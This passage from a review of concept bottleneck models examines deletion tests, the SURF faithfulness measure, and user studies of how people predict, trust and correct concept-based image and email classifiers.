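The tree is about as accurate as LaBo with far fewer concepts per class, and random words help it less. But random words still give 64.9% accuracy on TinyImageNet, only six points below real concepts, so much of the accuracy there doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

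These trees are also shallow, with only four branching points each. For 200 bird species, that means about 51 branches per point on average, so at least one step is a large classification problem. Deeper trees would make each choice simpler, but they were less accurate when the number of concepts was fixed. Each branching point in a deeper tree has fewer concepts available, and errors accumulate along the path as they do across the constraints of a Sudoku board. If each of four steps is independently right 97% of the time, all four are right only 89% of the time.

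A language model names the branches, and these names can be as unreliable as those of the concepts. In one published example, the classifier correctly identifies a belted kingfisher through the branch "Songbirds & Passerines", a group that doesn't include kingfishers. One of the concepts along that path is "orange streaks", which the photograph doesn't show.

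## Removing the top-ranked concepts to test an explanation

Researchers knew the correct rule for the Sudoku boards and robots, but they rarely do for other tasks. They can still test a ranked list by removing concepts and seeing whether the predictions change. The sufficiency test keeps only the top n concepts. If the list contains the main evidence, most predictions should stay the same. The comprehensiveness test deletes the top n concepts, which should make many predictions fail. In both tests, researchers compare the results with those for n randomly chosen concepts.

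### Top concepts compared with random ones

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* applies both tests to MM-CBM, a model that adds one concept layer to CLIP's image encoder and another to its text encoder. The image layer scores the concepts in a photograph. The text layer scores how closely each concept relates to a class name, and these scores replace the weights of an ordinary head. Negative scores become zero. With I for the image's concept scores, T for the class's and s for a learned scale,

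class score = s · (sum of the five largest products IⱼTⱼ) / (‖I‖ · ‖T‖).

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Without deletions, it was 81.74% on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB.

| Dataset | n | Top n kept | Random n kept | Top n deleted | Random n deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 47.44 | 18.34 | 59.91 | 74.51 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 70.73 | 36.15 | 31.62 | 62.48 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 79.16 | 54.91 | 12.87 | 47.80 |
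| ImageNet | 5 | 81.72 | 76.42 | 3.86 | 22.08 |
| CUB | 1 | 40.36 | 19.21 | 43.16 | 58.79 |
| CUB | 2 | 62.28 | 38.91 | 20.90 | 41.19 |
| CUB | 3 | 72.59 | 57.24 | 7.58 | 27.24 |
| CUB | 5 | 76.46 | 75.04 | 2.02 | 8.51 |

Keeping only three concepts preserves most of the accuracy on both datasets, and deleting them removes most of it. The random concepts are a demanding comparison because they come only from the concepts that contribute positively to the prediction, typically about ten per image. Five chosen at random from ten include 2.5 of the top five on average, which helps explain why they do nearly as well as the top five.

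The results for keeping the top five concepts follow almost automatically from the model's design, because the predicted class keeps all five terms of its score while the other classes can only lose terms. The top concepts' advantage over random ones is also unsurprising, since deleting the largest terms of a sum lowers it at least as much as deleting the same number of other terms. The rate at which accuracy changes with n is more informative, because it shows that most decisions depend on about three concepts. Neither test checks whether the scores match the concepts' names.

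### How fast accuracy falls

Alshami and colleagues deleted concepts one after another, starting with those that had the largest effect on the correct class's score. On CUB, models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the head lost accuracy fastest. Concept embedding models, which pass a vector for each concept, lost accuracy most slowly on all three datasets tested. Alshami and colleagues conclude that these models spread their evidence over many concepts. A slow decline doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is wrong, since the prediction may depend on many concepts.

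Some models that discover their own concepts still classified some images correctly after many concepts were removed. Alshami and colleagues think this accuracy probably comes from the constants in the model's head. Even with no concepts left, the constants give one class the highest score, and that class will be right for some images.

A few always-active concepts can also dominate the results. *FaCT* (2025), which proposes an image classifier designed so that each concept's contribution to the output can be traced, reports a second test that left these concepts in place. Accuracy still fell more sharply when concepts were deleted in the order of its ranking than in the order of competing rankings.

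### What it means to delete a concept

In these tests, the same concept can look important or irrelevant depending on which value the researcher chooses to replace its score. A standardised score of zero means that a concept is present to an average degree, not that it is absent. In the example with species A and B, "hooked bill" had a score of −1 and contributed 0.6 to A's lead of 1.2. Setting the score to zero halves the lead, because the model now treats the bill as averagely hooked. But if −1 is the typical score for a straight bill, replacing it with the value for "absent" leaves the lead at 1.2.

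In MM-CBM, zero is the lowest possible score, so setting a score to zero comes closer to marking the concept as absent. But deletion can still create patterns of scores that the model never saw in training. In a separate experiment, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* kept the scores of concepts that an object detector had labelled as present and set all others to zero. Accuracy fell to 50.73% on ImageNet and 52.50% on CUB. Replacing all scores with the detector's yes-or-no labels gave 49.41% and 58.64%. The paper attributes the replacement's poor results partly to unfamiliar patterns of scores and partly to concepts the detector missed. A drop in accuracy after deletion may therefore reflect an unfamiliar pattern as well as the loss of the deleted concepts.

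Deleting a concept removes only its contribution to a linear head's output, but a non-linear head may respond to the resulting unfamiliar pattern in ways that have little to do with how it classifies real images.

Redundant concepts can also look unimportant when a test deletes only one at a time. Suppose "red crest" and "black mask" each add 2 to a cardinal's lead over its closest rival, and everything else together subtracts 1, so the lead is 3. Deleting either concept leaves a lead of 1, and the prediction stays the same. Deleting both turns the lead into −1 and changes the prediction.

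Retraining after each deletion, as in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, can greatly change the resulting accuracy. When *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* cut the CUB model from 370 concepts to the 50 top-ranked ones, accuracy was 10.10% without retraining and 38.62% with it. The first figure measures how much the trained model depended on the missing concepts, and the second measures how accurate a new model can be without them.

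### Letting the model fill in the gaps

*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a deleted concept as unknown. Its model learns which concepts tend to occur together, which imply others and which exclude each other, and it estimates the uncertainty of each concept prediction. A deleted concept gets a probability of 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty. The model then estimates the concept's value from related concepts before predicting the class.

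A set of concepts is called sufficient if the model, using only that set, predicts both the classes and the concepts themselves on validation images at least as well as it does with all the concepts.

To find one set for all classes, Sui and colleagues rank concepts by

score of concept i = average |∂ℓ/∂pᵢ| × average aᵢ,

where ℓ is the correct class's score and pᵢ the concept's final probability. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the concept affects the class score. The gate aᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the original prediction for the concept the model keeps instead of relying on related concepts. A concept therefore ranks high if it matters to the class and the others can't easily replace it. Sui and colleagues take the shortest sufficient list from the top of this ranking, then drop any concept it doesn't need.

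For individual classes, they instead use a greedy search that starts with no concepts. At each step, the search checks which of the two kinds of performance is further from its target and adds the concept that improves it most. Finally, it removes unnecessary concepts. They don't compare the two methods on the same task, so the results don't show which finds smaller sets.

| Dataset | All concepts | One set for all classes, 90% of performance | One set for all classes, 100% | Average set for one class | Classes with a sufficient set |
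|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 24 | 16 | 18 | 6.6 | 5 of 5 |
| CUB | 112 | 64 | 99 | 8.4 | 166 of 200 |
| Synthetic login events | 12 | 8 | 12 | 10.5 | 4 of 4 |

One set can serve all the bird species, but it contains 99 of the 112 concepts. The set has to be large partly because the model must also recover the deleted concepts, which it might not need for predicting the species.

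The sets for individual species are much shorter, but some are less informative than they look. The western gull's set contains only "white crown". Given only that yes-or-no concept, the model must give the same answer for every species with a white crown. The set counted as sufficient because the search used only images of western gulls, without testing whether the model would mistake other birds for them.

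Sui and colleagues checked this in their final test by supplying the true values of the selected concepts. For each species, they averaged the share of its own images that the model accepted and the share of other images that it rejected. The CUB sets scored 97.4% on average. This measure is lenient with 200 species, since mistaking five other species for the western gull would lower that species' score by only about 1.3 points. Using the true values also makes the test easier than classifying photographs, especially if those values come from the usual majority vote.

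The printed sets also don't specify whether a concept should be present or absent. The set of ten concepts for the cardinal includes "blue forehead" and "yellow underparts", which cardinals don't have, so the model presumably uses their absence. Unlike prime implicants, these sets have no guarantee, because they rely on values the model fills in.

### Measuring faithfulness without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests because researchers don't know how to remove a concept cleanly and the altered inputs may be unrealistic. They test whether a simple calculation can turn an explanation back into the model's outputs instead. They study explanations that use concepts found after training to explain the last layer of ordinary networks.

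They criticise two earlier measures of this kind: one from ICE, a method that finds concepts by splitting a network's features into parts, and the completeness score behind ConceptSHAP. Both rebuild the network's features from the concept scores and then run the original last layer. A reader couldn't easily do this mentally, especially with ConceptSHAP's trained two-layer network. Neither measure uses the importance values that readers see, so errors in those values don't affect the result. Both are also limited to the predicted or correct class.

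Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF, which uses the explanation as a weighted sum:

estimated score of class i = Σₖ importanceᵢₖ · concept scoreᵢₖ.

They compare these estimates with the model's actual scores for all classes. They also convert both into probabilities and calculate the distance

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|,

averaged over images. It is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

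In the example with species A and B, the model's scores of 2.9 and 1.7 give A a probability of 77%. If we keep only the two contributions to each species that are largest in absolute value, the scores become 2.4 and 1.6, and A's probability falls to 69%, a distance of 0.08. An accuracy test would not detect this change, because A still has the higher score.

To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built a perfect explanation from the weights of a network's last layer. They then randomised the importance values, and then the concepts too. The distance should start at zero and grow with each step.

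| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's calculation | ICE's calculation | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importance values | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importance values and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

Only SURF behaved as expected. ConceptSHAP's calculation did best with random concepts. As in the experiments with random words, a trained network can sometimes recover the right answer from meaningless inputs. Kumar and Ahuja didn't run this check on deletion tests, so their case against those tests relies on the arguments about clean removal and unrealistic inputs.

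They then used SURF to score seven methods on a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. Each method had five concepts per class, except the sparse autoencoder, which had the same total number of concepts shared among the classes. The last column shows how often the weighted sum gave the same top class as the network.

| Method | Distance | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
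| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Checking only the predicted class is a weak test, since ICE's explanations almost always gave the right class but badly wrong probabilities. In a separate task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. Allowing more concepts per class didn't reliably help. On the object task, only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept by several directions instead of one, improved steadily as concepts were added.

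SURF treats every method's importance values as weights in a sum, although some methods were not designed for this. ConceptSHAP's values divide up accuracy rather than class scores, so they can be correct by their own definition and still work badly as weights. SURF would also penalise a correct explanation of a head in which concepts interact, because no weighted sum can reproduce such a head exactly.

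### Two rules with the same test results

Even a perfect result on both deletion tests doesn't show how the concepts combine. Suppose the ranking for a cardinal is "red crest", "black mask", "thick bill", all three are present, and deleting a concept makes it absent. The tests can't distinguish a model that predicts "cardinal" when the crest and mask are present from one that requires the crest and at least one of the other two.

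| Concepts left | Test | Crest and mask | Crest and either of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | Keep top 1 | Not a cardinal | Not a cardinal |
| Crest, mask | Keep top 2 | Cardinal | Cardinal |
| Mask, bill | Delete top 1 | Not a cardinal | Not a cardinal |
| Bill | Delete top 2 | Not a cardinal | Not a cardinal |
| Crest, bill | Neither | Not a cardinal | Cardinal |

The two tests give identical results for both rules, and the top two concepts pass both tests. But if something hides the bird's mask, the prediction changes only under the first rule. Neither test covers that case, because both remove concepts in ranked order. With ten concepts, the two tests together cover at most 20 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

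## What people can do with ranked concepts

Deletion tests and measures such as SURF check how well an explanation fits the model, without anyone having to read it. To measure an explanation's value to readers, researchers have studied whether people like it, can predict the model's output from it, notice when the model is wrong, or make better decisions themselves. An explanation that does well on one of these measures doesn't always do well on the others.

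*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains bird classifications by parts of the image, scores people separately on predicting the model's answer and on identifying the bird. The two tasks have different correct answers when the model is wrong. If it mistakes a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's sparrow, someone who answers "Le Conte's" has predicted the model correctly but misidentified the bird.

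### More concepts, worse recognition

For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each person saw ten photographs of scenes. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, respectively, and marked which ones were in each photograph. The interface used their answers to calculate a score for each of four classes, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

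| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the class with the highest calculated score was the model's prediction. All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing, but the concept groups did little or no better than those shown example images. The standard deviations were 22 to 30 percentage points, so a lead of 3 to 5 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

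Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts would give the model's class the highest score. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have reached 100%. The interface added up the scores, so participants didn't have to work out how the concepts combined. Their errors came from misjudging what was in the picture.

In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts after seeing how often each explanation matched the model. Of the participants, 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. Label-free CBM is close to that limit, with 25 to 35 weights per class, while LaBo far exceeds it, with 10,000 phrases for birds.

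### Different images, different concepts

The same paper shows that a list can change even when the model stays the same. To explain an ordinary network, researchers often run it on a separate set of images with concept labels, called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, by fitting a sparse linear model from the concept labels to the classifier's predictions. These were the concepts with the largest weights for two of the classes:

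| Class | ADE20k | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Corn field | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |

Other methods had the same problem. When the researchers labelled 123 of the network's units with each dataset, 60 units got very different names. One was "pool table" with ADE20k but "horse" with Pascal. The two datasets also produced nearly perpendicular concept activation vectors for the same concept, with an average similarity below 0.1, although each vector detected its concept fairly well on its own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the datasets differ in how often each concept appears. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

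A trained concept bottleneck model doesn't need a probe dataset, because its head sets the weights. But the images used to train its concept layer still affect what each score measures, as Schmalwasser and colleagues found with abstract patterns.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. They trained linear classifiers on a standard network's features and scored them with a precision measure that adjusts for how common each label is. The median score on CUB was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. This gap makes it less plausible that a network first detects the concepts and then uses them to predict the species. It also fits the evidence that bottleneck models often predict concepts from a bird's overall look.

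### Emails and sparrows

The largest test of whether concepts improve decisions is *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 705 participants after exclusions. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 classified photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows.

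Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. One had no help, and another saw only the model's predicted label. A third group also saw six concepts, and the fourth could switch those concepts on or off and watch whether the prediction changed. Everyone judged ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight and wrong about two. The participants who saw its predictions knew it could make mistakes.

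The concepts appeared as six boxes, blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if not. For the sparrows, a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides pointed to Le Conte's, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest pointed to Savannah. The instructions explained which species each concept favoured, but the boxes didn't show weights, contributions or a ranking.

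| Participants' accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Adjustable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

All three kinds of help significantly improved accuracy on emails, but only the two that included concepts did so on sparrows. Neither group with concepts did significantly better overall than the group with only the label in either experiment. The model alone would have scored 80%, about three points below the best groups.

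The sparrow experiment also lost 196 of its 551 recruits because they failed an attention check, and 130 of these were in the group without help. Bogani and colleagues assigned the last 151 recruits to whichever groups needed more people, but found the same results when they analysed only the first 400.

### Following the model when it is wrong

On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that concepts can help people catch errors, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). Because there were only two classes, every wrong answer on these emails matched the model's. People without any help did about as well as those with concepts, so the concepts seem to have protected people from the misleading label without making them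 better at judging these emails.

The sparrow results differ from this pattern. The published averages imply an accuracy, on the birds the model got wrong, of roughly 70% without help, 55% with the label and 50% with the label and fixed concepts. People who could adjust the concepts scored 60%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The benefit of help came from the birds the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74% without help to 85% with the label and about 90% with concepts.

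People gave only one answer, after seeing the model's prediction, so we can't tell who changed their mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as abandoning a correct first answer because of wrong advice. Measuring it would require asking people before and after they see the prediction.

Mistakes in the concepts may also make people reject correct predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues found that each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 28% when the concepts were fixed, but not when people could adjust them. The difference between the two groups was significant, though neither effect was significant by itself.

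### Why corrections helped with sparrows but not emails

Koh and colleagues tested corrections by copying the true values from the data, but real users have to decide which concepts to change. Bogani and colleagues found that they usually chose sensibly:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when the model had the concept wrong | 22% | 33% |
| Changed when the model had it right | 9% | 5% |
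| Accuracy on items with a change | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items without a change | 83% | 79% |
| People who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the concepts. People agree more easily on whether a sparrow's chest has stripes than on whether an email has an "operational tone". Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the concepts for sparrows and 74% for emails.

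Another possible explanation is that users had little to gain from correcting the email model's concept estimates, since even perfect corrections would hardly have improved its predictions. When the model's head received the dataset's concept labels instead of the model's own estimates, accuracy on test emails rose only from 92.3% to 93%. For sparrows, the same replacement raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%.

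Excluding people who never changed a concept raised the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly better than the 79% with labels alone (p = 0.049). But this removes less engaged people from only one of the two groups. Self-selection could therefore explain part of the result, though Bogani and colleagues argue that it can't explain all of it, because the same exclusion didn't produce a similar improvement for emails.

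They conclude that people can make better decisions with concept bottleneck models than alone or with an unexplained prediction, but only if they find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and use the interactive feature. The evidence for an advantage over working alone is strong, but the advantage over an unexplained prediction depends largely on the comparison that leaves out inactive users.

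### Doctors and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington et al., 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that diagnosed 70% of them correctly. Participants could adjust each concept with a slider, and half of them also saw heatmaps.

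The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time on the 32 images where they changed a concept, compared with 82% on the other images. Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts helped the doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But the doctors may have adjusted concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. The seven doctors who made changes were about as accurate overall as the five who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Every doctor saw concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing them improved diagnoses.

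In the second study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from one of two models, and Furby and colleagues compared the players' moves with a published strategy guide.

| Players' accuracy | Advice only | Advice and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Concepts improved accuracy overall (p = 0.042), although each group had only 13 people and the test was one-sided. Letting people adjust the concepts had no significant further effect on accuracy.

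Concepts can interact, as in blackjack. A player with a total of 13 should usually stop if the dealer shows a 6 but take another card if the dealer shows a 10. The model's two-layer head could represent this interaction, and players could explore it with the sliders. They undid about a quarter of their changes, which suggests that some were experimenting. But Furby and colleagues measured the players' moves and their agreement with the model, and didn't test whether the players had learned how the model combined the two concepts.

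### Liking an explanation

People can find an explanation helpful and still misjudge the model's prediction. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such explanations misleading. In its product inspection study with 32 participants, 3.1% of the concept model's explanations were misleading, the lowest share of the three systems tested.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied what affects people's ratings of an AI's performance. Thirty-three participants rated, from 0 to 100, a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation was a set of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised.

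| What the snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same action and the same position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Various actions, same position | 54.8 |
| One wrong action, same position | 56.6 |
| Same action, various positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface feature, such as clothing | 31.9 |

Participants noticed when the AI seemed to ignore a person's position, the factor that matters most for safety. But they gave similar ratings to an AI that generalised sensibly over actions and one that consistently mistook one action for another. Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When the AI called a scene dangerous and gave a precise explanation, it scored 91 from people who agreed and 41 from people who disagreed.

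More information doesn't necessarily increase trust. In both of Bogani and colleagues' experiments, people who had adjusted concepts were less inclined than people with labels alone to say that the system would outperform a human novice. The two groups' overall trust scores didn't differ significantly.

### Predicting from single concepts or pairs

*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) came closest to testing whether people benefit from seeing how concepts combine. Its model computes each class score from terms for single concepts and pairs of concepts. The explanation for a bird photograph listed the seven terms that contributed most, about three of which were pairs.

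Participants first studied eight photographs with explanations, four for each of two species the model had predicted. They then saw five new explanations without the photographs and guessed which species the model had chosen. About 150 people took part in each experiment. The results exclude people who got the first question wrong and cover only the other four questions.

| Explanation | Model's prediction identified |
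|---|---|
| Single concepts and pairs | 71% |
| Single concepts from a linear model | 67% |
| LIME, a linear approximation of a black-box network | 65% |

People can predict a model's choice from a ranked list of contributions more accurately than the 50% expected from guessing. Including pairs of concepts helped slightly (p = 0.038, one-sided test). Lists with pairs contained more information because each pair names two concepts, but simply making the lists longer than seven terms lowered accuracy.

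Participants could have succeeded by matching each new list to the ones they had studied, without understanding what a pair meant. In *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), people read a logical rule in plain language and judged whether a question-answering system would answer particular questions correctly. The majority's judgment was right on 16 of 20 questions. This shows that people can often apply an explicit rule, which a ranked list doesn't provide.

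These studies directly support ranked lists for only one of the four outcomes, prediction. The improvements in decisions and the better resistance to wrong email labels came from unranked concepts. To find out whether ranking adds anything, researchers would have to show people the same concepts in ranked and random order.

None of these studies directly tested whether people understood how the concepts combined. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) shows how researchers could measure understanding separately, though its model of bicycle demand had no concept layer. It tested people on the model's contribution patterns and also scored their own predictions. In a similar test, researchers could show someone how much "red crest" and "black mask" contributed to a prediction of "cardinal", then ask whether the model would still make that prediction if a branch hid the mask.
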